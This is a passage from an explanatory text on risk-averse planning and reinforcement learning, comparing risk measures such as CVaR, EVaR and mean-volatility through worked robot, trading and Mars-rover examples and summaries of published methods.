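Let X be the return from one run, and let E mean the average over runs. The main rules score X as follows:

- *Worst case:* the lowest possible value of X.
- *Mean minus variance:* E[X] − c × variance, where c is the price of each unit of variance.
- *Exponential utility:* −(1/λ) ln E[e^(−λX)], which is its certainty equivalent.
- *Value at risk (VaR):* the largest number that X reaches with probability at least 1 − α. If α is 5%, at least 95% of runs do this well or better.
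- *Conditional value at risk (CVaR):* the average of X in the worst fraction α of runs.

All five apply to the total over a run, not to the variation in reward from one step to the next.

Suppose the owners of the rock-collecting robot must choose one of four policies for a whole mission, and losing the robot means losing its samples too. Staying on rock yields 70 samples for certain. Exploring a canyon yields 80, or 300 if the robot finds a rich deposit, which it has a 10% chance of doing. Crossing gravel yields 100, with a 0.1% chance of losing the robot. Crossing sand yields 110, with a 2% chance of losing it.

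| Rule | Rock | Canyon | Gravel | Sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 70 | 102 | 99.9 | 107.8 |
| Worst case | 70 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean minus variance (c = 0.025) | 70 | −6.9 | 99.7 | 101.9 |
| Exponential utility (λ = 0.05) | 70 | 82.1 | 97.2 | 74.6 |
| VaR (α = 5%) | 70 | 80 | 100 | 110 |
| CVaR (α = 5%) | 70 | 80 | 98 | 66 |

Sand is the most dangerous policy, yet it ranks first under expected return and under two of the five rules. Gravel ranks first under another two, and the canyon under the worst-case rule. So to follow premise 4 and trade some expected return for steadiness, the owners also need to choose a rule and a setting for it.

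VaR favours sand because it leaves out the worst 5% of runs, which include the entire 2% chance of disaster. *Safe RL* (Petrik, 2023) gives this as the first limitation of VaR. If losing the robot also destroyed 1,000 samples stored elsewhere, the VaR of sand would still be 110, but its CVaR would fall from 66 to −334. VaR can also change abruptly with α. If the owners lowered α from 5% to 1%, the VaR of sand would drop from 110 to 0.

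CVaR must be calculated carefully when there are only a few possible results. The worst 5% of sand missions consist of the 2% that lose the robot and another 3% that collect 110 samples, so the average is (0.02 × 0 + 0.03 × 110)/0.05 = 66. Petrik warns against the common shortcut of averaging all results at or below the VaR. For sand, that would include every mission and give 107.8.

Mean minus variance ranks the canyon last, even though the canyon always yields more than the rock, because the chance of finding 300 samples raises the variance so much. Wang and Chapman (2021) give a similar example with costs in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*. If variance is given a weight of 4, a certain cost of 1.2 scores better than a random cost that is never above 1.

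The table uses matching settings for exponential utility and mean minus variance, with c equal to half of λ. But the returns from sand are far from a bell curve, so its scores under the two rules are very different: 74.6 with exponential utility and 101.9 with mean minus variance.

A different weakness of exponential utility is that its ranking depends on the units, while CVaR's does not. If each sample weighs 10 grams and the owners count grams instead of samples but keep λ at 0.05, the rule becomes ten times as risk-averse and its top choice changes from gravel to the canyon.

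Another advantage of CVaR over VaR is that it always accounts for the benefit of spreading risk. Suppose one large robot collects 100 samples but has a 4% chance of being lost. Two half-sized robots collect 50 each, with independent 4% risks of loss. Using the two smaller robots reduces the chance of getting nothing from 4% to 0.16%. At a 5% cut-off, CVaR rises from 20 to 48.4, but VaR falls from 100 to 50 because the chance of losing at least one robot is 7.8%.

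VaR is still useful for some purposes. Requiring it to stay above a given level is a form of chance constraint, which limits the probability of a specified failure.

### Working backwards from the end

Planners usually solve a sequential problem by working backwards from the last decision, as in the plan for the gambler who needed $6. This method, called *dynamic programming*, takes far less work than comparing whole plans.

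The method works for expected return because the samples a robot has already collected don't affect which action is best from now on. It also works for exponential utility. If the robot has w samples and will collect a further Y, then

E[e^(−λ(w + Y))] = e^(−λw) × E[e^(−λY)].

The factor e^(−λw) is the same for every remaining option, so it can't change their ranking. The planner can replace each uncertain future with its certainty equivalent and then work backwards to the preceding decision.

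Petrik notes that discounting brings the best policy closer to risk-neutral as time passes, even if the dangers stay the same. With a discount factor of 0.9, a sample collected after 20 days has only 12% of its full weight, so a λ of 0.05 has the same effect on that day's choice as an undiscounted λ of about 0.006.

Mean minus variance doesn't allow this kind of backward calculation, because a reward's effect on the variance depends on what happened earlier and on what would have happened with different luck. In Bowling and colleagues' example, an agent that has just received 1 by chance turns down another free 1 to keep its total the same in every run. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) point out in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* that a decision-maker who has received unexpectedly large rewards may even try to lose some of them.

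They also prove that finding the best policy is *NP-hard* in general, so a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. Their proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums. For example, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 can be divided this way because 5 + 8 = 3 + 4 + 6.

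Mannor and Tsitsiklis turn the puzzle into a sequential problem. With probability one half, the run ends immediately with a total of 0. Otherwise, the decision-maker goes through the list and chooses whether to add or subtract each number. The return has zero variance only if this total is also always 0, which requires that the numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. A method that could always tell quickly whether a zero-variance policy exists would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

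This result concerns the hardest cases. Mannor and Tsitsiklis also give exact and approximate methods that are practical when rewards are small whole numbers and the policy can depend on the total so far. If the policy can depend only on the current state and the time, the problem remains hard even with such rewards.

### When CVaR reverses its own plan

A simple backward calculation also doesn't work for CVaR. For example, suppose a robot has a 5% chance of meeting a dust storm. If there is no storm, it collects 100 samples. After a storm, it can return to base with 10 samples, or press on with an equal chance of finishing with 40 samples or being lost with none.

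Before the mission, the owners compare plans by CVaR at 5%. The worst 5% of missions are the ones with a storm. In those missions, pressing on gives an average of 20 samples and returning gives 10, so the owners plan to press on.

Then a storm arrives, and the owners repeat the calculation. They now lose the robot in the worst 5% of outcomes, so pressing on scores 0 and returning still scores 10. They now want to return, even though their original plan already allowed for a storm. Economists call a rule *time-consistent* if it never leads to such a reversal.

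CVaR recommends the original plan despite its even chance of ruin. Within the worst 5% of missions, CVaR is a plain average, so it allows as much risk there as a risk-neutral rule would. It also gives no weight to results outside the worst 5%, so a policy that collected only 50 samples in good weather would score just as well as one that collected 100. Owners can avoid this second problem by giving some weight to the ordinary average too.

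The reversal, like the disagreement over the lunch bets, matters little for a robot with a fixed policy. But a team that recalculates every morning may follow a mixture of plans that nobody would have chosen at the start.

### Adding the running total to the state

One repair is to add the running total to the state, which also helps rewards to express risk aversion. For CVaR, the method depends on another way to write the formula:

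CVaR = the maximum over z of z − E[shortfall of X below z]/α.

The number z acts as a target. For a fixed target, the planner only has to minimise the average shortfall, which ordinary dynamic programming can do if the state includes the total so far. The planner then repeats the calculation with other targets and keeps the best result.

In the storm example, 40 is one of the best targets. After the storm, returning with 10 samples leaves a shortfall of 30, while pressing on leaves a shortfall of 0 or 40, which averages 20. A robot that keeps its target therefore still prefers to press on, and the reversal disappears. Keeping the target makes the robot stick to its plan but doesn't make the plan any safer.

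Carpin, Chow and Pavone (2016), in *Risk Aversion in Finite Markov Decision Processes Using Total Cost Criteria*, applied this approach to runs that end at an unknown time. They argue that total undiscounted cost suits most robot missions because missions end and their later costs matter as much as their early ones. They simulated a robot that had to reach a target by a deadline, where moving faster made failure more likely. To keep the calculation manageable, they limited the length of a run and rounded its accumulated cost. Their method requires that the robot have some chance of reaching the end of the run whatever actions it takes.

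Using the larger state can greatly increase computing time. Wang and Chapman report earlier tests on two simulated systems. For a thermostat, computing a policy took 2 minutes with exponential utility and 25 minutes with CVaR. For a network of stormwater tanks, it took 10 minutes with exponential utility and 136 hours with CVaR, even with 30 processor cores. They hadn't written the code for speed, but that alone can't explain a gap of about 800 times.

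Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, use a similar repair for mean minus variance. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and using any other number in place of the mean makes that average larger. So they begin with a guess at the mean, y, and find the policy that maximises

E[X − c(X − y)²].

This is an ordinary average, so dynamic programming works once the state includes the running total. The next step is to replace y with the new policy's actual mean and repeat until nothing changes.

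The method always settles on a policy that is the best among similar ones, but another may be better overall. In Bowling and colleagues' example, with c = 3 and a first guess of 1.5, the best policy is to always add 1. Its mean is 1.5, so the method stops with a score of 0.75. With a first guess of 1, the best policy is to add the opposite of the first award. Its mean is 1, so the method stops there too, but with a score of 1. In Xia and Yu's tests, the method found the best policy for investment and for managing queues, but sometimes stopped at a worse one when managing warehouse stock.

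### Applying the measure afresh at each step

A second repair is to work backward from the end and apply the risk measure separately at every step. This gives a *nested* risk measure. The value of a state is then the immediate reward plus the CVaR, not the average, of the next state's value. The step-by-step exponential utility in Thoppe and colleagues' example works the same way.

Nesting is time-consistent by design and needs only the original states. In the storm example, the calculation starts after the storm, where returning to base scores 10 and pressing on scores 0. The plan is therefore to return, and the owners have no reason to change it later.

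But nesting can exaggerate danger. Suppose a robot collects 100 samples unless it fails, and its total chance of failure is 0.25%. If the failure comes without warning, the CVaR at 5% is 95. Now suppose a warning light comes on in 5% of missions and the robot fails in 5% of those, so the total chance of failure is still 0.25%. After a warning, the worst 5% of results are all failures, so that state has a value of 0. Seen from the start, the worst 5% of missions are the ones with a warning, so the whole mission also has a value of 0. Adding the light lowers the mission's value from 95 to 0, even though a warning light can't make a mission worse.

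The exaggeration can even be infinite. The doctoral thesis *Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Su, 2025) gives an example in which every step adds a penalty of 1 and the run may end after each step. If the chance of continuing is 5%, the total penalty averages about 1.05 across all runs and only about 2.05 across the worst 5%. But nested CVaR at 5% treats continuing as certain at every step, so its total grows without limit. Su notes that this contradicts an earlier published theorem.

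Petrik compared methods on five test problems, including a gambling game and stock management. On all five, nested CVaR scored lower than ignoring risk. It is a poor substitute for ordinary CVaR in runs with many steps, where a small risk of ruin matters most.

### Games played once

*Risk Aversion in Markov Decision Processes via Near-Optimal Chernoff Bounds* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) combines the convenience of exponential utility with a guarantee about the probability of a bad result. The motivation is that people can play some games only once. Saving for retirement takes too long to repeat, and someone who is hit while crossing the road may not get another chance. In such cases, the average over many runs may be a poor guide to the one run that happens.

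Only crossing the road involves ruin, and expected return can already include that. A lack of repetition doesn't by itself justify risk aversion. But Moldovan and Abbeel claim only that expected return might not be the best objective.

They let J be the total cost of a run and δ the chance of a bad result that the planner will tolerate. They then choose the policy that minimises the *Chernoff functional*:

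C = the minimum over θ > 0 of θ ln E[e^(J/θ)] − θ ln δ.

The guarantee is that the cost reaches C or more with probability at most δ. It follows from Markov's inequality, by which a quantity that is never negative has at most a probability of mean/k of reaching any level k. Applied to e^(J/θ), this gives

P(J ≥ C) ≤ E[e^(J/θ)] / e^(C/θ).

The right-hand side equals δ when C = θ ln E[e^(J/θ)] − θ ln δ. Every value of θ gives a valid bound, so the planner can use the lowest bound.

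For a fixed θ, finding the best policy is an exponential utility problem, which dynamic programming can solve. Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm solves this problem for a range of θ values and picks the best result. It took about ten times as long on average as risk-neutral planning. Setting δ to 1 gives the policy with the lowest average cost, and setting it to 0 gives the policy with the lowest worst-case cost.

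The guarantee is conservative. If costs follow a bell curve and δ is 1%, C is about 3.0 standard deviations above the mean, but only 1% of runs exceed a cost about 2.3 standard deviations above it.

Their first test was a grid with a reward of 35 for reaching the goal, a penalty of 35 for hitting a trap, and a penalty of 1 for every ordinary move. A move went in the intended direction 93% of the time and in each of the seven other directions 1% of the time. They planned for 14 values of δ and found five main routes. Lower values gave longer routes that stayed further from the traps.

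At δ = 0, however, the policy moved at random. With enough bad luck, any action could lead to a trap, so every action had the same worst result and the rule could not rank them. The table of four policies shows the same problem on a smaller scale: gravel and sand tie at 0 under the worst-case rule, although sand is twenty times as likely to destroy the robot.

This paralysis affects any machine that can't reduce its chance of ruin to zero. In the grid, allowing a δ of one in ten billion was enough to produce a sensible route. Wang and Chapman say worst-case planning suits problems where engineers know firm limits on what can go wrong, and they report that it has been very successful in aerospace. It works there because a good design can make even the worst outcome within those limits acceptable.

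Moldovan and Abbeel's second test used real flight records from February 2011. A traveller has to get from Shreveport in Louisiana to Rafael Hernández Airport in Puerto Rico for an important meeting. At each airport, the traveller can board the next flight or wait, and a delay may mean missing a connection. The route with the lowest expected time averages 12 hours 21 minutes but has an 8% chance of taking 22 hours. A more cautious route has a 99% chance of taking less than 16 hours 19 minutes. It leaves Shreveport about three hours earlier and goes through New Orleans and New York.

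This clearly illustrates trading speed for reliability, but a traveller who knows when the meeting starts could directly maximize the chance of arriving on time. The Chernoff functional is more useful when there is no exact deadline, or when being very late is much worse than being slightly late.

### Entropic measures for runs that end

The Chernoff functional is now better known as *entropic value at risk* (EVaR), with the sign changed for rewards instead of costs. Su's thesis studies EVaR and exponential utility for total undiscounted reward in problems where every policy eventually reaches an end. This part of the thesis develops *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2024), published the year before.

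The main result is that, for both measures, some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal, provided the best achievable score is finite. The robot doesn't need to remember its total or the date. Su adapts standard planning methods to find such a policy. Unlike most earlier work, the results allow rewards to be positive in some states and negative in others. The thesis also includes methods that learn a policy by trial and error, without knowing the probabilities in advance, and proves that they converge to the best one. The tests used small problems.

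Su also shows that discounting and a real chance of ending are not interchangeable for a risk-averse decision-maker. Suppose every step costs 1. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no end, the return is exactly −10. With no discounting and a 10% chance of ending after each step, the return averages −10 but varies from run to run. A risk-neutral decision-maker treats the two cases alike. Under exponential utility, the first case scores −10 for every λ, while the second scores about −13 when λ is 0.05 and −30 when λ is 0.1. When λ is above about 0.105, the second case scores minus infinity.

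Moldovan and Abbeel had already noted that discounting could differ from modelling the chance of losing a machine explicitly. This matters for ruin because a designer who uses a discount factor to represent that chance removes the uncertainty that a risk-averse rule should respond to.

EVaR can be far from CVaR when disasters are rare, although Su describes it as a close approximation. At the 5% level, crossing gravel has a CVaR of 98 but an EVaR of about 47, and crossing sand has an EVaR of only about 15, so an agent using EVaR would choose the canyon. EVaR is never higher than CVaR at the same level, so it is a safe lower bound, but sometimes a very cautious one.

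The thesis tests EVaR on a gambler who can stop at any time and keep the money, must stop on reaching 7 units, and wins each bet with probability 68%. Going broke counts as −1. At an EVaR level of 20%, the best policy is to stop immediately, whatever the starting amount. At 40%, the best policy is to bet one unit at a time but stop on falling to 1 unit, so the gambler never goes broke. Under the best policies at 70% and 90%, the gambler always finishes with either 7 units or nothing.

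A gambler who starts with 3 units and follows the 40% policy has a 79% chance of reaching 7, and otherwise stops with 1. Continuing to bet one unit at a time until reaching 7 or going broke raises the chance of reaching 7 to 90%, with a 10% chance of ruin. Stopping at 1 avoids ruin completely but lowers the average score from about 6.2 to 5.7. This is possible because stopping carries no risk, which isn't true for a robot that might fail on any day it operates.

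## Keeping performance steady during operation and learning

Premise 5 of the argument for caution is that a decision-maker that learns while operating must avoid dips in performance between one version of its policy and the next. Such dips are one of three things that people call variability. If a share-trading program makes $1,000 in one run and loses $500 in another under the same policy, that is *return variance*. If it gains $200 on Monday and loses $150 on Tuesday within a single run, that is *reward volatility*. If a new version earns less on average than the one it replaced, that is *performance oscillation*. Reducing one doesn't necessarily reduce the others.

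### Reward volatility

Bisi and colleagues define reward volatility for a policy with a discount factor γ. Give the reward at step t a weight of (1 − γ)γ^t, so that the weights add up to 1, and let J be the policy's average reward with these weights. J is then the expected return multiplied by 1 − γ. Reward volatility is the average squared distance of single rewards from J:

ν² = (1 − γ) × E[(r₀ − J)² + γ(r₁ − J)² + γ²(r₂ − J)² + …]

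Their objective, *mean-volatility*, is J − λν², where a larger λ means more aversion to uneven rewards.

They also prove that return variance is never more than ν²/(1 − γ)². To see why, pick a run at random and then pick one of its steps according to the weights. The variance of the reward at that step is ν², and it has two parts:

ν² = (1 − γ)² × return variance + average variance within a run.

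The second part can't be negative, which gives the limit. A policy with steady rewards must therefore have fairly steady totals.

The limit can be very loose. Suppose γ is 0.99 and a single coin toss at the start of a run sets every reward in it to +1 or −1. The reward volatility is 1 and the return variance is 10,000, exactly at the limit. If a fresh toss sets each reward, the volatility is still 1 but the return variance is only about 50, because good and bad steps mostly cancel. Reward volatility does not capture this difference, which matters a great deal for ruin. A reserve of 20 that changed by the reward at each step would run out within 100 steps in half of all runs with the single toss, and in about 5% with fresh tosses.

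Steady totals don't imply steady rewards either. Bisi gives the example of a share that swings widely during an investment period but ends at its starting price. Someone who held it throughout would have a return with no uncertainty but high reward volatility.

### A loss in the middle of a certain gain

Bisi's thesis works through a case with no chance in it at all. A program repeatedly chooses between two paths of two steps each. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards are as follows:

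| Path | First step | Second step | Discounted total | Reward volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | −1 | +1.11 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Rough | −10 | +11.11 | 0 | 111 |

Both totals are certain, so a rule that penalises return variance treats the paths as equal. Mean-volatility favours the calm one.

If the second step's reward is slightly higher on both paths, at 1.39 on the calm path and 11.67 on the rough one, the average reward per step becomes 0.13 for the calm path and 0.26 for the rough one. Penalising return variance then leads to the rough path however large the penalty, because the return has no variance on either path. Under mean-volatility, any λ above about 0.0011 leads to the calm path.

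A trading desk has reason to care about the loss of 10 if its managers check its results every day. If they close any desk that loses more than 5 in a day, the rough path ends after one step and the desk never makes the gain of 11.67. The total is certain only if someone will finance the desk through the loss.

But if the designer knows the closing rule and puts it in the model, expected return is enough to reject the rough path. Reward volatility is more useful when nobody knows how large a loss the managers or lenders would tolerate, or when uneven daily results are harmful in themselves.

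### Tests on financial data

Bisi and colleagues designed *trust region volatility optimization* (TRVO) for this objective, and Bisi reports two tests of the algorithm. In the first, the program traded the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, using daily prices from the 1980s to 2019. Each day it could bet a fixed stake on a rise or a fall, or stay out, and it paid a small fee for changing position. It based its choice on the last ten days' price changes, its current position and the time left in the 50-day run.

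The comparison included a method that penalises return variance and one that applies an exponential function to each reward. TRVO had lower reward volatility than either at the same expected return, from near 0 to about 0.15 per run. TRVO and the variance method had about the same return variance where their results overlapped. However, the variance method's results clustered at low returns, partly because it had not finished learning in the same number of updates. All these results come from the training data.

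The second test is more informative because it used new data. The program traded the dollar against the euro and the yen, making a decision every minute, or 1,170 a day. It trained on 2017 prices for 50 million steps, or about 43,000 trading days, so it must have replayed each day more than a hundred times. Expected returns reached roughly 0.03 in training but only about 0.006 in testing on 2018 prices.

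Policies with little or no risk aversion earned the most in training, but more risk-averse policies did better in testing. The less risk-averse policies had probably learned accidental patterns in the 2017 prices. If so, penalising volatility can protect against unreliable estimates, much like betting less than the Kelly rule recommends.

Neither test included ruin. The stake stayed the same after losses, and the S&P 500 program could trade for all 50 days however much it lost. The tests therefore give no direct evidence that steadier rewards would have kept a real trading desk open.

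Researchers have since used TRVO for *hedging*, where steadiness is the main purpose. A bank that sells an option, which gives the buyer the right to trade an asset at a set price, can offset its risk by trading the asset. The standard method, the Black–Scholes delta hedge, uses a formula to set how much of the asset to hold. Frequent adjustments keep the bank's results steady but add transaction costs. *Option Hedging with Risk Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that TRVO outperformed the delta hedge when these costs were included. *Reinforcement Learning for Credit Index Option Hedging* (Mandelli, Pinciroli and colleagues, 2023) found the same in tests that included real market data. It studied options on an index of credit default swaps, which are a kind of insurance against companies failing to pay their debts.

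### Why an update can make a policy worse

Many learning programs use some form of *policy iteration*, which alternates between two steps. The program estimates the return from taking each action once and then following its current policy. Then, in each state, it switches to the action with the highest estimate. If the estimates are exact, the new policy is at least as good as the old one in every state.

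Small errors in the estimates can remove this guarantee. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) cites the result that if no estimated value is wrong by more than ε, the new policy's value can fall by at most 2γε/(1 − γ). The paper scales values to the same range as single rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, an error of 0.001 allows a fall of about 0.2, a fifth of the whole range.

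One cause of such falls in performance is that a program that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick one it has overrated. Another is that the new policy may often visit states that the old policy rarely visited, and the program has little data on those states.

Suppose a robot has to work two more days before it can recharge, and on each day it can make an extra trip to collect one more sample. One extra trip is harmless, but two drain the battery and strand the robot, which then loses the 20 samples it would have collected later. The current policy makes no extra trips, so the program has no experience of a low battery. The program therefore estimates that an extra trip on either day is worth one sample and switches to making both, which gains two samples but loses 20.

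If the robot instead makes each extra trip with probability α, the expected change is

2α − 20α².

The net gain is positive when α is below 0.1 and highest when α is 0.05. The gain grows in proportion to α, but the loss grows with α² because stranding the robot takes two extra trips.

### Small steps with guaranteed improvement

Kakade and Langford apply the same principle in *conservative policy iteration*. Instead of adopting the proposed policy outright, the program follows it with probability α at each step and otherwise follows the old policy. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is to take that action once than to follow the old policy throughout. Let A be the average advantage of the proposed policy's actions in the states that the old policy visits, and let M be the largest size of that advantage in any single state. Then

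change in value ≥ α/(1 − γ) × [A − 2αγM/(1 − γ(1 − α))].

When α is small enough, the first term is larger than the second and the policy must improve. If rewards lie between 0 and R and A is positive, setting α to (1 − γ)A/(4R) guarantees an improvement of at least A²/(8R). With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and A = 0.1, the program should follow the proposed policy on only one step in 4,000. The guaranteed gain is then 0.00125.

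The full algorithm estimates A from samples and stops when A is too small to distinguish from error. With a probability the designer can set as high as desired, every update before that point is an improvement.

Mixing two policies is awkward when each is a large neural network. *Trust region policy optimization* (TRPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2015, allows any new policy that stays close to the old one. It measures closeness by *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is 0 when two policies give every action the same probability and grows as those probabilities differ more. Changing an even choice between two actions to 60/40 gives a divergence of 0.02, and changing it to 90/10 gives 0.51.

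TRVO adapts this idea to mean-volatility. Bisi and colleagues show that

new score ≥ old score + average advantage − 2γM/(1 − γ) × D,

where D is the largest divergence in any state, M is now the largest advantage of any action, and the advantages take volatility into account. The program picks the new policy that makes the right-hand side as large as possible. Keeping the old policy would make it equal to the old score, so the best choice can't be worse than that.

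Volatility adds a complication because it depends on the average reward J, which changes with the policy. TRVO uses the old policy's J when calculating the new policy's volatility. Since the average squared distance is smallest when measured from the true average, this can only overstate the new policy's volatility, so the guarantee still holds.

The guaranteed updates are tiny. Suppose a program with a discount factor of 0.99 chooses between two actions with equal probability in every state, and their advantages are 0.1 and −0.1. Raising the better action's probability from 0.5 to 0.5 + δ adds 0.2δ to the average advantage, while the penalty is about 39.6δ², so the best guaranteed update raises that probability to about 0.5025.

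Practical versions take larger steps. *Algorithms for Reward-based Coherent Risk Measures in Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Bonetti, 2021) explains that they replace the penalty with a limit on the average divergence across the states the program visits, rather than the largest divergence in any state. They also estimate advantages from samples and approximate the calculation. The proof of improvement no longer covers these updates.

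Conservative policy iteration assumes that the program can restart in states drawn from a distribution the designer chooses. Kakade and Langford contrast this with "irreversible" experience along a single path, which is all a rover on Mars has. Their guarantee applies to average performance across the restart states. They note that an update can't always improve both this average and performance from the usual starting states.

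### A floor under the policy's value

*Reliable Critics* (Eshwar, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) addresses errors in value estimates. It proposes *reliable policy iteration*, which requires every estimate to be no greater than the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for what follows. This ensures that no estimate is above the true value. Suppose a machine earns 1 at every step and the discount factor is 0.9, so its true value is 10. An estimate of 8 meets the requirement, because 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, but an estimate of 12 doesn't, because 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8.

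The method also requires that no estimate falls from one update to the next. It moves the estimates as far as possible from their previous values while meeting both conditions. The policy's true value can still dip, but never below the current estimate.

In *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case*, Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues combine a floor on a policy's value with cautious mixing of old and new policies. They argue that TRPO and PPO derive from conservative policy iteration but run in conditions where its guarantees often fail, which can lead to oscillation or poor final policies. Their method guarantees a minimum gain at each step, measured from the old policy's floor rather than its true value. If a policy is worth 10 and its floor is 8, an update can improve on the floor and still lower performance from 10 to 9.

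In simulated stock management, reliable policy iteration learned faster and reached better policies than approximate versions of earlier methods. On a task with few rewards, the more conservative version learned slowly but often found better final policies. The guarantees hold only if the estimates pass the test for every action in every state. The practical version for neural networks only penalises estimates that fail the test, but its estimates stayed below the true values in tests that included balancing a pole on a cart.

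For a machine that can be ruined, a performance floor is useful only if it is high enough to rule out ruin. One way to start is to set the floor by assuming the machine receives the lowest possible reward forever. The machine will always meet that floor, even if it suffers the failure the designer wants to prevent.

### Whether steadiness prevents ruin

The two-mode machine shows what penalising reward volatility can do about ruin. Its fast mode earns half as much again per step as its careful mode but is twice as likely to fail. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 0 at every step after a failure, the mean-volatility scores are:

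| Weight on volatility (λ) | Careful mode | Fast mode | Fail immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 12 | −0.07 | −2.47 | 0 |

A moderate penalty favours the careful mode, because each failure creates a large gap between the rewards before and after it. A heavy penalty favours immediate failure, and a heavy penalty on return variance can do the same.

Bonetti makes this objection with a simulated gardening robot that can go to its goal quickly, go there slowly, or drive straight onto the grass, where it may hit people. Driving onto the grass gives the lowest possible reward and ends the task. Yet mean-volatility ranks it first when λ is large enough, because it produces so little variation. The measure isn't *coherent*, a term for risk measures that meet certain standards of consistency. One standard is that a policy whose results are never lower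 than another's must score at least as well.

Bonetti proposes two coherent alternatives based on single-step rewards. One takes the mean reward and subtracts up to half the average absolute distance from it, and the other is the CVaR of single rewards. Neither ranked driving onto the grass first, but coherence doesn't guarantee enough caution. With the largest permitted penalty, the first still scores the fast mode above the careful mode, 1.05 to 0.83. CVaR at 5% gives both modes and immediate failure the same score of 0, because the steps after a failure make up more than 5% of the total weight in every case. At 20%, it scores the careful mode higher, 0.55 to 0.26.

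All these calculations assume that the designer knows the chances of failure. A program that has to learn them cannot use reward volatility as a warning, because it is zero in either mode until the machine fails.

Guaranteed improvement doesn't rule out ruin either, because the guarantee applies to the average result. In the battery example, making each extra trip with a probability of 0.05 raises the expected result by 0.05 samples, but it also raises the chance of stranding the robot from zero to 0.25%. That risk may be worth accepting, but anyone who wants to limit the chance of ruin has to impose that limit separately.

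Avoiding dips in performance can slow learning, which leaves a machine using a risky policy for longer and can add more total risk than a short dip would. The robot in the earlier example learns in 30 days at a 3% daily risk of failure and then faces a 0.1% daily risk. A second robot never gets worse, and its daily risk falls steadily from 1% to 0.1%. If the second robot takes 100 days to learn, it has a 58% chance of surviving them, compared with 37% for the first robot over the same period. If it takes 300 days, its chance is 19%, compared with 31%. The second robot is safer only if it finishes learning within about 195 days.

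A program that explores slowly can also miss information it needs. Kakade and Langford describe a row of 50 states in which two of the three actions lead away from the goal. A program that starts by choosing at random needs about 10^15 steps to reach the goal once, and until then it can't tell which actions help. In another example, learning in one state reduced the time spent in a second state from 20% to as little as one step in ten million, so learning in the second state almost stopped. Learning would also almost stop in a dangerous state that the program rarely visited. Avoiding that state protects the machine, but the program's estimates for it remain guesses, and a gust of wind or a later update may take the machine there anyway.

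Training in a simulator avoids much of this difficulty because a simulator can be restarted without limit. The currency-trading program learned from recorded prices, so its bad versions lost no real money. Premise 5 matters most when a simulator is too inaccurate to replace learning on the real machine, or when conditions change once the machine is in use.

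## Planetary robots: limiting the chance of losing the mission

The argument for caution applies more strongly to a planetary rover than to almost any other machine, because a mission usually has one vehicle, nobody can travel to repair it, and a replacement takes years to build and launch. But rovers also wear out gradually, which calls for different planning than sudden failure does.

### Sudden failures and gradual wear

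NASA's twin rovers Spirit and Opportunity landed on Mars in 2004 with planned missions of 90 *sols*, or Martian days. Universe Today's *When Should Robots Take Risks Exploring Other Worlds?* reports that Spirit got stuck in soft sand on 1 May 2009 and stayed there for the rest of its mission. It could still study the ground around it, but it could no longer drive to a slope that would tilt its solar panels towards the winter sun. Spirit didn't survive the Martian winter of 2010, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the agency's Mars rovers. Opportunity lasted 5,111 sols, until a dust storm in 2018 blocked its sunlight.

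The helicopter Ingenuity, which travelled to Mars with the Perseverance rover, also flew far more than NASA had planned, making 72 flights instead of up to five. Its rotor blades broke while it was landing from the last flight, on 18 January 2024. Investigators concluded that the smooth, rippled sand had given its navigation camera too few features to track. Its electronics still worked, but it never flew again.

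Rough ground has damaged Curiosity, which landed in 2012, more gradually. The first break in its wheel treads had appeared by March 2017, but the rover was still working in October 2026, after driving more than 38 km. *Risk-Aware Planetary Rover Operation*, which describes a route-planning tool for Mars rovers, lists soft soil and pointed, embedded rocks among terrain hazards. Soft soil trapped Spirit, while sharp rocks have mostly shortened the life of Curiosity's wheels.

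Suppose each drive does an average of 1 unit of damage to a rover's wheels, with a standard deviation of 1, and the wheels fail at 1,000 units. The wheels will last about 1,000 drives, give or take 32. Now suppose the wheels never wear, but each drive has a 0.1% chance of trapping the rover. The average life is again 1,000 drives, but 39% of rovers will get stuck within the first 500.

Wheel wear averages out within a single run, so a team can treat wheel life as a budget and compare routes by their average damage. That approach doesn't work for the risk of getting trapped, because a team with one rover has no other runs to average over. Real wheels fall between these cases, since one sharp rock can do a lot of damage and a badly worn wheel can fail suddenly.

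### A robot that learned to fall

Kuindersma and colleagues suggested that a robot on the moon might need predictable policies. They tested risk-averse learning on uBot-5, a 19 kg robot that balances on two wheels, stands about 60 cm tall at the shoulder and had to protect itself in a fall. They knocked it over by swinging a 3.3 kg weight into it on a rope. The robot had about a quarter of a second to brace itself with its arms, and the learning program chose how stiff to make the joints, on a scale from 0 to 1.

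Each fall was scored on how violently the robot's body accelerated and how much power its arm motors used, with a penalty if the fall damaged the robot. Higher scores were worse. The only damage was broken steel cables in the elbows. The program looked for the stiffness that minimized the average score plus twice the standard deviation.

Stiff arms had a low average cost because they often reduced the body's acceleration, but they sometimes broke a cable. The program started with soft arms and made them stiffer over 45 falls. It ended at a setting with a slightly higher average cost than the stiffest arms but a lower risk of damage. The researchers then recorded 52 more falls at random settings, which confirmed that this setting was close to the best for the program's objective.

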